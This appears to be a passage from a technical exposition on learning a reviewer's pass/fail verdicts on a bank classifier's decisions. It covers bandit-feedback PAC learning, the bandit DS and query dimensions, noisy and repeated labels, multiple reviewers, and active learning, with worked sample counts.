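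The table compares these counts with those for a bank that can run g itself. Such a bank can use the whole remaining allowance, 0.09 and 0.009, to learn f. The counts for linear rules come from solving the double-sample bound numerically. They assume the application has 7 numerical features, which gives a VC dimension of 8.

| | Judgements if the bank can run g | Judgements if g must be learned from the same sample |
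|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions over 20 features | 207 | 429 |
| Conjunctions, with 20 percent of judgements wrong | 1,032 | 1,285 |
| Linear rules on 7 features | 1,955 | 4,366 |

The last column assumes that the learner sees the classifier's outputs only for judged applications. A regulator with a file of past decisions can learn g from the whole file and ask for judgements on only a small part of it. With 10,000 past decisions, it can learn a conjunction for g with ε_g = 0.002. That leaves 0.088 for f, so 219 judgements are enough without noise.

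The assumption that a commercial classifier follows a conjunction is also optimistic. If it doesn't, N_g for an error share of 0.045 rises from 429 to 19,714 outputs, and the best conjunction's disagreement with g also counts towards the total error.

### When the theorem is unnecessary

If the bank can run g on any application, it doesn't need to learn g. It can compare f̂ with the classifier's actual outputs, so the terms for learning g disappear. If the bank only wants to predict the reviewer's verdicts, it doesn't need the comparison either. It can learn the acceptability function directly, with the original 185 judgements for conjunctions or 1,728 for linear rules, however complicated the classifier is.

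If only the rate of agreement matters, the learner can estimate it from the judgements without learning either rule. For a reviewer who passes only exact matches, the rate of agreement is the pass rate, and 265 accurate judgements are enough to estimate it to within 0.1. If a known 20 percent of the judgements are wrong at random, the learner can correct for this but needs 736 judgements, because the errors shrink a difference of 0.1 in the true pass rate to 0.06 in the observed one.

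Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, make a similar comparison for auditors who measure differences in a model's decisions between groups. They estimate that learning the model first takes about d/ε² queries, where d measures the class's complexity, such as its VC dimension. Estimating the rates directly takes about k/ε² queries for k groups, regardless of the class.

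Learning can still take fewer judgements than direct estimation when the class is small and contains the right rule. In the table, a bank that can run g needs 207 judgements to learn a conjunction, compared with 265 for a direct estimate. The difference grows as ε shrinks, because the number of judgements grows like 1/ε for learning and 1/ε² for direct estimation. With ε = 0.01, learning a conjunction takes 1,847 judgements and a direct estimate takes 26,492. However, the smaller count applies only if the reviewer's labels follow a conjunction, whereas the direct estimate is valid for any reviewer.

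Yan and Zhang point out in *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) that a company might change its model after an audit, which is another reason to learn more about g. Suppose a group contains 200 equally likely applicants, and the class of possible models can produce every pattern of decisions on them. An auditor checks a random 100 and gets a good estimate of the group's approval rate. The company can then switch to a model that makes the same decisions on those 100 applicants but different ones on the rest, which could move the approval rate by as much as 50 percentage points. An audit that determines the model's decisions on nearly all applicants prevents such a large change, as long as the company keeps every audited decision the same.

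*Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a study of black-box language models that score text, reports that a copy of a model took roughly 500 to 750 queries to become reliable. The study's own method calculates upper and lower bounds on the difference between groups and chooses queries that should bring those bounds closer together.

### Carrying fairness over to the classifier

Telukunta and Nadendla wanted the bound in order to transfer a reviewer's fairness properties to a classifier whose outputs are close to the reviewer's labels. One such property, individual fairness, requires similar people to get similar outputs. They proved that if the reviewer's labels for two similar applicants differ by less than δ, and the classifier's outputs are always within ε of the reviewer's labels, then the classifier's outputs for those applicants differ by less than 2ε + δ.

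Here ε is the tolerance t, and δ is a difference between outputs, not a failure probability. For example, suppose the reviewer's scores for two similar applicants differ by at most one point, and the classifier's score is always within one point of the reviewer's. Then the classifier's scores for the two applicants differ by at most three points. Telukunta and Nadendla published an early version of this result in *On the Identification of Fair Auditors to Evaluate Recommender Systems* (2020).

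We learn little about approve/deny decisions from this result. Telukunta and Nadendla (2021) set ε to 1 for such classifiers and note that the inequality is then always true, because two outputs differ by at most 1. A smaller ε avoids this, but the condition then requires the classifier to match the reviewer on every application, which makes the conclusion obvious.

The larger difficulty is that the result requires the classifier to be close to the reviewer on every application, while the corrected theorem only limits how often they disagree. If the classifier is outside the tolerance on 10 percent of applications, 19 percent of random pairs include at least one such application, and the 2ε + δ limit can fail for all of those pairs. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, show that individual fairness generalizes from a sample to the population if violations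 are allowed in a small share of random pairs, but not if it must hold for every similar pair. If similar pairs are rare, though, that small share could include most of them.

Small groups cause a related problem for fairness between groups, because all the disagreements could fall on one group. Suppose self-employed applicants make up 8 percent of the total, and we want the gap between their approval rate and everyone else's to be nearly the same for the classifier as for the reviewer. The two gaps will be within 0.1 of each other if the classifier and the reviewer disagree on at most 0.1 × 0.08, or 0.8 percent, of all applications. This follows from an argument that Yan and Zhang use for learned models.

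## Recovering the person's own label when there are many

If the bank wants to replace a bad risk score with the reviewer's own, it has to learn the intrinsic label f(x). Judgements of a fixed classifier's outputs may never identify that label, as in the example of the nine reviewers who fail everything. The bank can avoid this by letting the learning program choose which label to show the reviewer.

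In each round, a random application x arrives, the program chooses a label for it, and the reviewer passes the label if it matches f(x) and fails it otherwise. Learning theorists call this bandit feedback, because a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") also sees only what the chosen machine pays. After the last round, the program returns a rule that labels every application. The rule's error is the probability that its label for a new application x differs from f(x). We assume for now that f belongs to a known class of labelling rules, F, and that the reviewer makes no mistakes.

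In some problems, pass/fail judgements are the only feedback available. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug trial in which each patient responds to exactly one of the available drugs. If a drug doesn't work, the doctors still don't know which one would have.

To compare methods, suppose the bank sorts applications into 20 types. The reviewer gives all applications of one type the same grade from 1 to 8, but knowing one type's grade doesn't help predict the others. F then contains all 8^20 = 2^60 ways of grading the types. If the reviewer wrote down the grades, the bound for finite classes would require 462 examples for an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.01.

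### Showing a random label

The simplest method shows a random label each time and keeps only the applications that get a pass. Each pass reveals f(x), so the program gets an ordinary labelled sample. With K labels, the method keeps every application with the same probability, 1/K, so the sample follows the original distribution. Daniely and colleagues prove that this takes at most about 3K times as many judgements as learning from full labels. In the example, the program needs 8 × 462 = 3,696 judgements on average to collect 462 passes.

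This method doesn't use the fails, which also rule out labelling rules. Suppose a rule h gives the wrong label to more than 10 percent of applications. On such an application x, the verdict contradicts h if the program shows f(x), which would fail if h were right, or h(x), which would pass. A random grade is one of these two with probability 2/8, so each judgement eliminates h with probability greater than 0.1 × 2/8 = 0.025. Adding up the chances of survival over all 2^60 rules, as before, shows that 1,848 judgements are enough. This is four times the number of full labels needed, and with K possible labels the factor is K/2.

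A factor of order K is unavoidable in this example because each fail rules out only one of the eight possible grades for a type, and judgements of other types don't help narrow them down.

### The bandit DS dimension

Other classes have many labels but few alternatives for each application. Suppose the bank knows that the reviewer gives every type either a 3 or an 8. One judgement per type is then enough, because a fail on 3 means 8. The Natarajan dimension is 20 whether the reviewer uses two grades or eight, so, as Daniely and colleagues point out, it can't determine the number of judgements by itself. They left open what does. Hanneke and colleagues answered this question, up to logarithmic factors, with the bandit DS dimension. (DS stands for Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, who introduced a version for full labels.)

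The definition uses the lists of labels that rules in F give to some applications x₁, …, x_d:

> A finite, non-empty set T of such lists is a **pseudo-box** with multiplicities N₁, …, N_d ≥ 1 if, for every list in T and every position i, T contains at least N_i other lists that differ from it only at position i. The **bandit DS dimension**, B, is the largest total N₁ + … + N_d of any pseudo-box.

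If every grading of the 20 types is possible, we can change any type's grade to seven others while keeping the rest, so B = 20 × 7 = 140. If the reviewer uses only two grades for each type, B is 20. If 19 types have two possible grades and one type has eight, B is 19 + 7 = 26, while K times the Natarajan dimension is 8 × 20 = 160.

A pseudo-box doesn't have to contain every combination of labels. For instance, six rules might give two applications the grades (1, 4), (1, 5), (2, 5), (2, 6), (3, 6) and (3, 4). Each pair has one neighbour that differs only in the first grade and one that differs only in the second, so the total is 2. The Natarajan dimension is only 1, because no two grades for the first application both occur with the same two grades for the second.

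Hanneke and colleagues prove that for ε and δ up to 1/16, the number of judgements needed is of order

B / ε,

up to factors that are logarithmic in K, 1/ε and 1/δ. The lower bound requires that some pseudo-box with at least two applications reaches the total B. To see why, consider a reviewer who gives every applicant the same unknown grade from 1 to 8. Here B is 7, but the program can test a different grade on each application, so seven judgements are enough however small ε is.

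### Halving the list of candidates

The learner that achieves the upper bound, ListCascade, narrows down the possible labels in stages:

1. The program starts with a list of all K labels for every application.
2. It shows labels drawn at random from the current lists, and keeps the applications that get a pass together with their labels.
3. From these examples, it learns a rule that gives every application a list about half as long. The new list must contain the right label for nearly all applications.
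4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until each list contains one label.

If the lists have length L, the program needs about L judgements to get one pass. The lists are long in the early stages, so each pass takes many judgements, but the program needs fewer passes because a long list has room for all the alternatives on most applications. Let d_L be the largest number of applications in a pseudo-box whose multiplicities are all at least L. Up to logarithmic factors, learning lists of length about L takes d_L/ε passes and therefore L·d_L/ε judgements. A pseudo-box with d_L applications and at least L alternatives for each has a total of at least L·d_L, so L·d_L can't exceed B. Each of the roughly log₂ K stages therefore takes about B/ε judgements.

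In the example with 19 two-grade types and one eight-grade type, only one type needs a long list, so the early stages require few judgements. A program could save just as many in this example by never showing an impossible grade. In more complicated classes, the possible labels for one application depend on the labels of others, and the learned lists reflect this dependence.

To show that the program can learn such lists, Hanneke and colleagues hide each example's label in turn and make a list for that example from the others. Their list learner leaves the right label out of at most 6·d·log₂ K of these lists, however large the sample, where d is the value of d_L at half the list length. A new application is in the same position as an example whose label is hidden, so a list made for it from n examples omits the right label with probability at most 6·d·log₂ K/(n + 1).

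This is an average over samples. To get a guarantee with a small failure probability, the program learns many lists from growing portions of the sample and keeps the labels that appear on more than half of them. If each list has L labels, at most 2L − 1 labels can be kept. Each stage may lose the right label on up to ε/log₂ K of the applications, so the losses add up to at most ε.

The explicit bound in the proof is far too large to use for deciding how many judgements to collect. For the 20 types and 8 grades, it is about 61 million judgements, although 1,848 random labels are enough. The theorem is still useful for seeing how the count grows with the class and the error target.

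### Why fewer judgements are not enough

For the lower bound, we take a pseudo-box with total B and give probability 1 − 16ε to the application with the smallest multiplicity. We split the remaining 16ε among the other applications in proportion to their multiplicities. We then draw the reviewer's list of labels at random from the pseudo-box.

Even if the program is given the labels of all the other applications, at least N_i + 1 labels remain equally likely for a rare application x_i. Each judgement of x_i tests only one of them. If the program has seen x_i at most N_i/2 times, its final guess for x_i is wrong with probability at least 1/4.

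If the program gets only M/(64ε) judgements, where M is the total multiplicity of the rare applications, it sees x_i an average of N_i/4 times, so the chance that it sees x_i more than N_i/2 times is at most one half. The program is therefore wrong on x_i with probability at least 1/8, and its average error is at least 16ε/8 = 2ε. By the same reasoning as in the lower bound based on the VC dimension, its error then exceeds ε with probability at least 1/15, which is more than the allowed 1/16. Since M is at least B/2, the program needs on the order of B/ε judgements.

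### Asking about a set of labels

A program can learn faster if one question covers several labels. Hutton and colleagues study questions like "is the right label in this set?", where the program chooses from a fixed collection of allowed sets. Their example is finding which bacterium has infected a patient when each drug works against a known group of species. If a drug works, the bacterium is in that drug's group, and if it fails, the whole group is ruled out.

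For eight grades, the program can ask whether the grade is in {1, 2, 3, 4} and then keep halving the remaining set. It finds the grade in three questions, but could need up to seven if it has to name one grade at a time.

To cover any collection of allowed questions, Hutton and colleagues define a refinement cost. Let C be a set of candidate labels, and suppose the program asks at most t questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers. The labels in C then fall into q groups, where labels in the same group would have produced the same answers. Separating all the labels would take |C| groups. The refinement cost is the smallest value of

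t · (|C| − 1) / (q − 1)

over all questioning strategies that separate at least two labels. A strategy that separates every label costs t, and one that achieves only part of the separation has its cost scaled up accordingly.

With single-label questions, t questions produce at most t + 1 groups, so the cost for eight grades is 7. If the program can ask about any set of grades, the cost is 3. The query dimension, D, is defined like the bandit DS dimension, but it uses the refinement cost of the alternatives at each position instead of their number. If the cost varies within the set of lists, D uses the smallest value. For single-label questions, D equals B.

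The table compares the dimensions for all gradings of 20 types with 8 grades. The last column applies the earlier counting argument with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. For set questions, the program asks about a random set of four grades each time, which separates any two given grades with probability 4/7.

| What the reviewer provides | Answers that identify one type's grade | Dimension | Judgements that are enough |
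|---|---|---|---|
| The grade itself | 1 | 20 | 462 |
| Whether the grade is in a chosen set | 3 | 60 | 809 |
| Whether one chosen grade is right | up to 7 | 140 | 1,848 |

The last column rises more slowly than the dimension, which determines the count only up to constant and logarithmic factors.

A verdict from a reviewer with a known tolerance also answers a set question. If the reviewer accepts grades within one point of their own, four well-chosen judgements identify any of the eight grades, and three can sort them into seven groups. The refinement cost is 3 × 7/6 = 3.5, which gives a query dimension of 70. Tolerance can make f easier to recover because one verdict can rule out several grades.

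Hutton and colleagues prove that, for any collection of questions, the program needs at least on the order of D/ε judgements, again provided that at least two applications together reach the dimension. Their proof follows the one for bandit feedback, with refinement costs in place of multiplicities. Their upper bound is of order D²/ε, up to logarithmic factors in K and 1/δ.

The learner used to prove the upper bound also halves lists of candidate labels. It works out a sequence of at most τ questions that would halve an application's current list. But it can ask only one question about each application, so it picks one at random from the sequence, favouring questions relevant to many of the candidates. From the answers, it learns to predict how the reviewer would answer such questions about any application. It then finds the candidate label that best fits the predicted answers, and keeps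 only the labels whose answers are very similar. This always removes at least half the list.

One factor of D comes from the difficulty of predicting the reviewer's answers. The other comes from τ, which can be as large as D up to a logarithmic factor. The more questions it takes to halve a list, the more accurate the predictions have to be, since a small mistake could remove the right label.

The second factor disappears if the questions are balanced, meaning that for any two or more candidate labels, some allowed question puts at least a fixed share of them on each side. A bounded number of questions then halves any list, so the upper bound falls to order D/ε and matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Questions about arbitrary sets are balanced because we can split the candidates so that at least a third fall on each side. Single-label questions are not balanced when K is large,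 but ListCascade gives a bound of order B/ε for them. For other collections, the gap between D and D² is still open.

### How the failure probability enters

Hanneke and colleagues also asked whether order (B + ln(1/δ))/ε judgements are enough for every class under bandit feedback. If so, lowering the failure probability δ would only add to the count. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2026) proved in *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* that for some classes, lowering δ multiplies the count instead.

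In their example, there are n groups of two labels. The reviewer uses labels from only one group, and the program isn't told which one. The reviewer chooses between that group's two labels by checking whether the number of yeses among certain hidden features is odd or even. The reviewer fails every label from the other groups, but also fails the wrong label from the right group, so a single fail doesn't rule out a group.

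If the program guesses at random between a group's two labels, the right group survives k tests without a pass with probability 2^(−k). The program therefore needs about log₂(1/δ) tests of each group, and tests of one group provide no information about the others. When δ is extremely small, it is cheaper to work out each group's odd-or-even rule from the fails until they contradict each other, which takes at most n + 1 fails per wrong group. The number of judgements needed is of order

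(n · min(n, ln(1/δ)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

although B is only 2n − 1. With δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so the effect is modest in the running example.

For other classes, a smaller δ only adds to the count. Zhang and colleagues give a class with the same bandit DS dimension, 2n − 1, that needs only order (n + ln(1/δ))/ε judgements, so B alone doesn't determine the effect of δ. They also improve the general bound for list halving to order (B·(log K)² + K·(1 + ln(1/δ)))/ε, for K of at least 2.

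### When no rule fits, or several labels would pass

If F may not contain f, showing random labels takes on the order of K/ε² judgements, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of rules. We might expect the factor K to remain, as it does when a rule fits perfectly. But Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification*, found a learner for finite classes that needs only order

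(K⁹ + 1/ε²) · ln(|F|/δ).

As ε shrinks, the term with 1/ε² dominates and K no longer matters. The program first shows random labels and uses the passes to find a suitable mixture of rules from F. It then shows a random label half the time and a label from the mixture the other half. With this mixture, the program shows the right label often enough on the applications where a rule is right that it can estimate the rule's accuracy with a precision that doesn't depend on K. For 8 labels, K⁹ is about 134 million, so if we ignore constants, this bound is smaller than K/ε² only for error targets below about 0.0002.

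The bank may also be content with any label the reviewer would accept. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that with finitely many labels, a program can learn from pass/fail judgements on labels it chooses whenever the class is learnable from the full sets of acceptable labels. Acceptable labels written by the reviewer can be less useful than these judgements.

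For example, suppose the bank contacts applicants by email, phone or letter. The reviewer either accepts email for everyone, plus phone or letter depending on the applicant, or accepts phone and letter for everyone but never email. Showing the reviewer "email" once is enough to find out which. If it passes, the program can always choose email, and if it fails, phone. But a reviewer who instead writes down one acceptable method each time might never write "email". The answers would then be a mixture of "phone" and "letter", which fits both possibilities, and if there are infinitely many kinds of applicant, no number of these examples is enough.

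### Verdicts on a fixed classifier's outputs

The theorems about B and D assume that the program chooses each question after seeing the application, so they don't cover a file of verdicts on a fixed classifier's outputs. To use these methods, the bank has to ask the reviewer about labels the program chooses, including many that its classifier would never give. The reviewer's own label must also not depend on which label the program shows, as an anchored reviewer's would.

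The theorems about B and D also assume that the reviewer's answers contain no mistakes, and mistakes can do more damage here than in predicting verdicts. A grade chosen at random from eight is right one time in eight. If the reviewer gives the wrong verdict 10 percent of the time, correct passes make up 11.25 percent of all judgements and mistaken passes make up 8.75 percent, so about 44 percent of the passes would attach a wrong grade to the application. The result of Erez and colleagues allows the reviewer's own grade to vary from one application to the next, even among identical ones, but each verdict must still be correct about whether the shown grade matches the reviewer's grade for that application.

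## Choosing which outputs to judge and how often

The counts for predicting verdicts assume the bank draws outputs at random and the reviewer judges each one once. A bank with a limited budget can often learn more by looking for outputs that are likely to fail, asking for second opinions, or letting the learning program pick the next case.

### Rare failures

Suppose the reviewer fails 2 percent of the classifier's decisions. A rule that passes everything would then have an error of only 0.02. A random sample of 185 judgements would contain three or four fails on average and would have a 2.4 percent chance of containing none.

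A useful ε is therefore far smaller than 0.1. With ε = 0.004, a rule that meets the target can miss at most a fifth of the failures. For conjunctions, this raises the number of judgements needed from 185 to 4,618 (18.47/0.004), of which only about 92 would be fails.

Alternatively, the bank can set a separate target for each kind of mistake. The missed-failure rate is the share of unacceptable outputs that the rule passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it fails. The counting argument applies to each rate separately, using only the person's fails for the first and only their passes for the second. Suppose the bank allows a missed-failure rate of 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, and splits δ equally between them. It then needs 96 fails and 959 passes. Finding 96 fails takes about 4,800 random judgements, so the number of fails needed determines the total.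 A rule that meets both targets could still raise about as many false alarms as there are real failures.

The elimination method for conjunctions never misses a failure if the class contains A and the marks are right. It never removes a feature that A requires, so it fails everything that A fails. It also learns only from passes, which are plentiful here, and about 940 random judgements reduce its false-alarm rate to 0.02. The smallest-box method also never misses a failure under the same conditions, but a program that fits linear rules can both miss failures and raise false alarms.

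The bank can also find failures faster by sampling more of the outputs that are likely to fail. Suppose an easily computed signal, such as a conflict with the bank's old scoring system, flags 10 percent of outputs, and these include 80 percent of the failures. If the bank judges 500 flagged outputs and 500 others, it can expect to find 82 failures, compared with 20 in a random sample of 1,000.

This sample no longer follows the distribution D, so the program has to reweight it. Flagged outputs make up 10 percent of cases but 50 percent of the sample, so each mistake on a flagged output counts as 0.2 mistakes, and each mistake on an unflagged one counts as 1.8. The weighted share of mistakes then estimates the error on D. But mistakes on unflagged outputs appear less often in this sample, so a guarantee for the overall error can take up to 1.8 times as many judgements. The bank still has to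 sample unflagged outputs because they include a fifth of the failures.

If no such signal exists, a model trained on the first judgements can provide one. *Improved Algorithm for Deep Active Learning under Imbalance via Optimal Separation* (Nuggehalli, Zhang and colleagues) describes an algorithm that finds the boundary between a rare and a common class and selects the most uncertain cases near it for labelling, which gives a more balanced sample.

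### Fresh cases or repeated judgements

When the reviewer makes random mistakes, the bank can use a judgement on a new case or on a second look at an old one. At a noise rate of η = 0.2, judging each case once multiplies the number of judgements needed by 1/(1 − 2η)² = 1/0.36, or about 2.8. If the bank collects three independent judgements per case and takes the majority, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. The same formula then gives a factor of about 1.6, but each case needs three judgements, so the total factor is about 4.8.

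Judging fresh cases is better than repeating judgements at every noise rate. By this rule, judging each case m times is better only if it multiplies 1 − 2η by more than √m. Taking the majority of three judgements multiplies it by 1 + 2η(1 − η), which is at most 1.5 and so less than √3, about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a sharper result for choosing the better of two classifiers in *Don’t Label Twice*. Given a large enough budget, one label per case gives the highest chance of choosing correctly. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings for small budgets and found no exception. Their theorem assumes, among other things, that wrong labels don't systematically favour the worse classifier.

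If the bank does collect several judgements per case, the program should count each one as a separate agreement or disagreement rather than take the majority, which discards the difference between a 3–0 and a 2–1 vote. In the proof of the smaller count for noisy labels, three judgements on a case where two rules differ contribute a factor of 0.8³ = 0.512, compared with 0.61 for their majority. The table gives the resulting counts for conjunctions, with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and η = 0.2.

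| Judgements per case | Different cases | Total judgements |
|---|---|---|
| One | 924 | 924 |
| Two, counted separately | 514 | 1,028 |
| Three, counted separately | 379 | 1,137 |
| Three, reduced to a majority | 475 | 1,425 |

Repeating judgements therefore takes more of the reviewer's time but uses fewer cases. If preparing a new case costs the bank more than about 25% of the cost of a judgement, two judgements per case are cheaper overall than one. If it costs more than about 80%, three are cheaper than two. Repeats are also the only option when the bank has run out of new cases. All of this assumes that the reviewer's mistakes on the same case are independent.

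In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) compared labelling more cases once with labelling fewer cases several times. They added random mistakes to the labels of 12 datasets and trained decision trees on them. In one experiment, 40 percent of the labels were wrong and an unlabelled case cost three times as much as a label. On 11 datasets, five labels per case gave more accurate trees than one label per case for the same money, and the two methods tied on the twelfth.

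Relabelling existing cases sometimes worked better than labelling new ones, even when new cases were free. On a dataset about mushrooms, relabelling was better with 100 existing cases and 40 percent of labels wrong, while labelling new cases was better with 50 existing cases and 20 percent wrong. Sheng and colleagues explain that cleaner labels can still improve accuracy after the learning curve flattens and more cases add little. These results don't apply to every learning program. Dorner and Hardt cite later work on fine-tuning language models in which new cases were a better use of the labelling budget at realistic noise levels.

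Which cases the bank relabels also matters. When Sheng and colleagues spread extra labels evenly, the trees' average accuracy was 73.7 percent. It rose to 79.5 percent when they chose cases where both the existing labels and a trained model left the answer uncertain. Choosing the cases with the most mixed labels worked badly, because most of the new labels went to a small group of cases, and cases with three identical wrong labels were never relabeled. When 40 percent of labels are wrong, the first three are all wrong on 6.4 percent of cases.

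Repeats can also be worthwhile in a test set if the bank wants to know a rule's actual error, not just which of two rules is better. With η = 0.2, a rule with an error of 0.1 disagrees with 26 percent of single judgements, and the bank needs to know η to calculate the actual error from that figure. The majority of five judgements is wrong only 5.8 percent of the time, so the same rule disagrees with 14.6 percent of the majorities.

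### Several reviewers

If several reviewers share the work, their standards may differ, and the bank has to decide whose verdict it wants to predict.

The simplest choice is to pool the judgements. If the bank sends each case to a randomly chosen reviewer, A becomes the verdict that most reviewers would give, and a case on which five reviewers split 3–2 has a noise rate of 0.4. Pooling can also put A outside the hypothesis class. Suppose three reviewers each use a conjunction that requires just one feature, and each requires a different feature. The majority then passes a case when at least two of the three features are a yes, which no conjunction can express.

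The bank can instead learn a separate function for each reviewer. With five reviewers who make no mistakes, each function is allowed a failure probability of 0.002, which raises the number of judgements needed to learn a conjunction from 185 to 201 per reviewer, or 1,005 in total. The bank can then see where the reviewers' standards differ and decide which to apply.

Pooling and separate functions both ignore the possibility that some reviewers are simply more careful than others. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, estimate each reviewer's reliability together with the rule. They worked on medical images, where several radiologists may give different opinions on a lesion and only a biopsy could settle whether it is cancer. In their model, reviewer j passes an acceptable output with probability α_j and fails an unacceptable one with probability β_j. The program alternates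 between these steps:

1. It starts by giving each case a probability of being acceptable, equal to the share of its reviewers who passed it.
2. It estimates each α_j and β_j by comparing the reviewer's marks with these probabilities, and fits a rule to them.
3. It updates each case's probability to ap/(ap + b(1 − p)). Here p is the rule's prediction, and a and b are the probabilities of the recorded marks if the output is acceptable or unacceptable.
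4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

For example, suppose one reviewer is right 95 percent of the time and two others are right 60 percent of the time. The first passes an output and the other two fail it. If pass and fail are equally likely under the rule, so that p is 0.5, then a = 0.95 × 0.4² = 0.152 and b = 0.05 × 0.6² = 0.018. The probability that the output is acceptable is 0.152/0.170, or 89 percent, although a majority vote would fail it.

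In Raykar and colleagues' experiments, the method outperformed majority voting, but it has no PAC guarantee and can settle on a poor solution, so they suggest running it from several starting points. It assumes that a reviewer is equally reliable on all cases of the same kind and that reviewers make mistakes independently. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is quite true of radiologists, who nearly all agree on advanced cancers. The method also assumes that each case has one right answer, so it will treat a reviewer with a defensible but unusual standard as unreliable and give that reviewer's marks less weight.

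*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* presents a method that estimates each reviewer's reliability from only one judgement per case, by checking how often the reviewer disagrees with the current model. The paper also proves that labelling many cases once each is better than labelling fewer cases repeatedly when the reviewers' quality is above a threshold.

Recent studies that favour many judgements per case mostly have a different goal. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) looked for the fewest ratings needed to compare machine learning models reliably when human raters disagree. On every dataset, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough for at least one performance measure, almost always with more than 10 ratings per item. Extra ratings per item helped most with measures that depend on the whole distribution of answers. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for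 Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be the better use of a fixed total number of ratings. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), simulating how individual raters behave across items raised the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

On the other hand, *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which predicted a whole panel's votes from a few of them, found that spreading the budget over more items was better in all 15 settings it tested. Each extra vote on the same item helped much less than the one before. On one dataset, the first additional vote reduced the prediction loss by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. A bank that wants to predict one reviewer's verdict, or the majority's, should therefore start with new cases. It needs more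 judgements per case if it wants to know how divided its reviewers are.

### Letting the program choose

In active learning, the program chooses which unjudged case the reviewer should judge next. The standard example is a threshold rule, where the reviewer passes an approval exactly when the applicant's score is at or above some cutoff. Suppose the bank wants an error of at most 0.01.

With random sampling, the program can use the lowest score that the reviewer passed as its cutoff. This cutoff misses the target only if no judged score falls in the 1 percent of cases just above the true cutoff. After n judgements, the chance of this is at most 0.99^n, so 459 judgements are enough to bring it below 1 percent.

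With active learning, the program can divide the applications into 100 equal groups by score and ask about an application at the middle boundary. A pass means the cutoff is at or below that score, and a fail means it is higher. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining groups, so 7 judgements leave a single group, which holds 1 percent of cases. If the bank doesn't know the distribution of scores, it can draw 459 unjudged applications and find the verdicts on all of them with 9 judgements. Dasgupta explains in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that the number of judgements needed to find a threshold with error rate ε grows like log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

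Choosing which cases to judge can also help when the rule is a conjunction. If the reviewer judges the 20 cases in which exactly one feature is a no, each rejection identifies a required feature, so 20 judgements identify the whole rule. This works only if the bank can find such cases or the reviewer is willing to judge invented ones.

### What limits the gain

One wrong answer sends a binary search to the wrong half. At a noise rate of η = 0.2, all 7 answers are right only 21 percent of the time. If the program takes the majority of 21 judgements at each step, the search succeeds with probability at least 0.99 and uses 147 judgements. The bank can show 21 different applications with nearly the same score, so that the reviewer doesn't rely on remembering an earlier answer. For conjunctions, 25 judgements of each of the 20 special cases are enough, or 500 in total, compared with 924 for random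 sampling. However, reviewers waver most near the boundary, where most of a binary search's questions fall. At a noise rate of 0.4, each step takes about ten times as many judgements as at 0.2.

For more complicated classes, the saving depends on how quickly the program can narrow down the cases worth asking about. At any point, several rules may still fit all the judgements. If they all agree on a case, judging it can't help to choose between them, so the program asks only about the region of disagreement, where at least two of these rules differ. The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures how large this region can be. Let DIS(r) be the set of cases on which at least two rules with an error of at most r disagree. Then

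θ = the largest value of P(DIS(r)) / r over all r > 0.

For a threshold, the rules with an error of at most r have cutoffs within r on either side of the true one, so P(DIS(r)) is at most 2r and θ is 2. Halving the remaining error also halves the region of disagreement. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) explains why asking only inside this region helps when there is noise. If the region holds 10 percent of cases, two rules whose overall error rates differ by 1 percentage point differ by 10 points inside it, so it is much easier to tell which rule is better.

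The coefficient is small for some useful classes of classifiers. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) gives a value of order √d for linear rules on d features when the cases are spread evenly over a sphere. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) proves an upper bound for decision trees that never test the same feature twice on a path. This bound grows like a logarithm raised to the power of the tree's height.

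In other problems, θ is as large as 1/ε and choosing which cases to judge hardly helps. Suppose the reviewer passes everything except one narrow band of scores, which holds 1 percent of cases and could be in any of 100 places. Each pass rules out only one place, so the program needs about 50 judgements for an even chance of finding the band, whichever cases it chooses. Dasgupta shows that the same is true of linear rules on two features when the cases lie on a circle, because a line can cut off any small arc.

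Finding the first fail takes most of the judgements. If the band holds at least 2 percent of cases, the program is certain to hit it by requesting judgements at 50 evenly spaced scores. Four more judgements at each edge then locate the band with an error below 0.004, for a total of 58. Random sampling would need 2,650 judgements for the same error, by the argument used for boxes. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) finds a similar pattern for linear rules on normally distributed features. If the rarer verdict has probability p, the number of judgements includes a term of order 1/p or 1/ε, whichever is smaller. No program can avoid this term when the labels may contain noise.

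If no rule in the class fits perfectly, the number of judgements still grows like 1/ε², but active learning reduces the main term for every class. Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that it multiplies this term by a factor proportional to the lowest error rate of any rule in the class. If the best linear rule is wrong on 7 percent of cases, the main term is about 14 times smaller than with random sampling, up to a constant factor. Earlier general bounds had an extra factor such as θ in this term, so they showed an improvement only for some classes.

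### Comparing two cases

For linear rules, the reviewer can also say which of two decisions is more clearly acceptable. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) shows how this helps when there are two features. The program draws 30 random cases, asks the reviewer to pass or fail each one, and then uses comparisons to find the passed case closest to the boundary.

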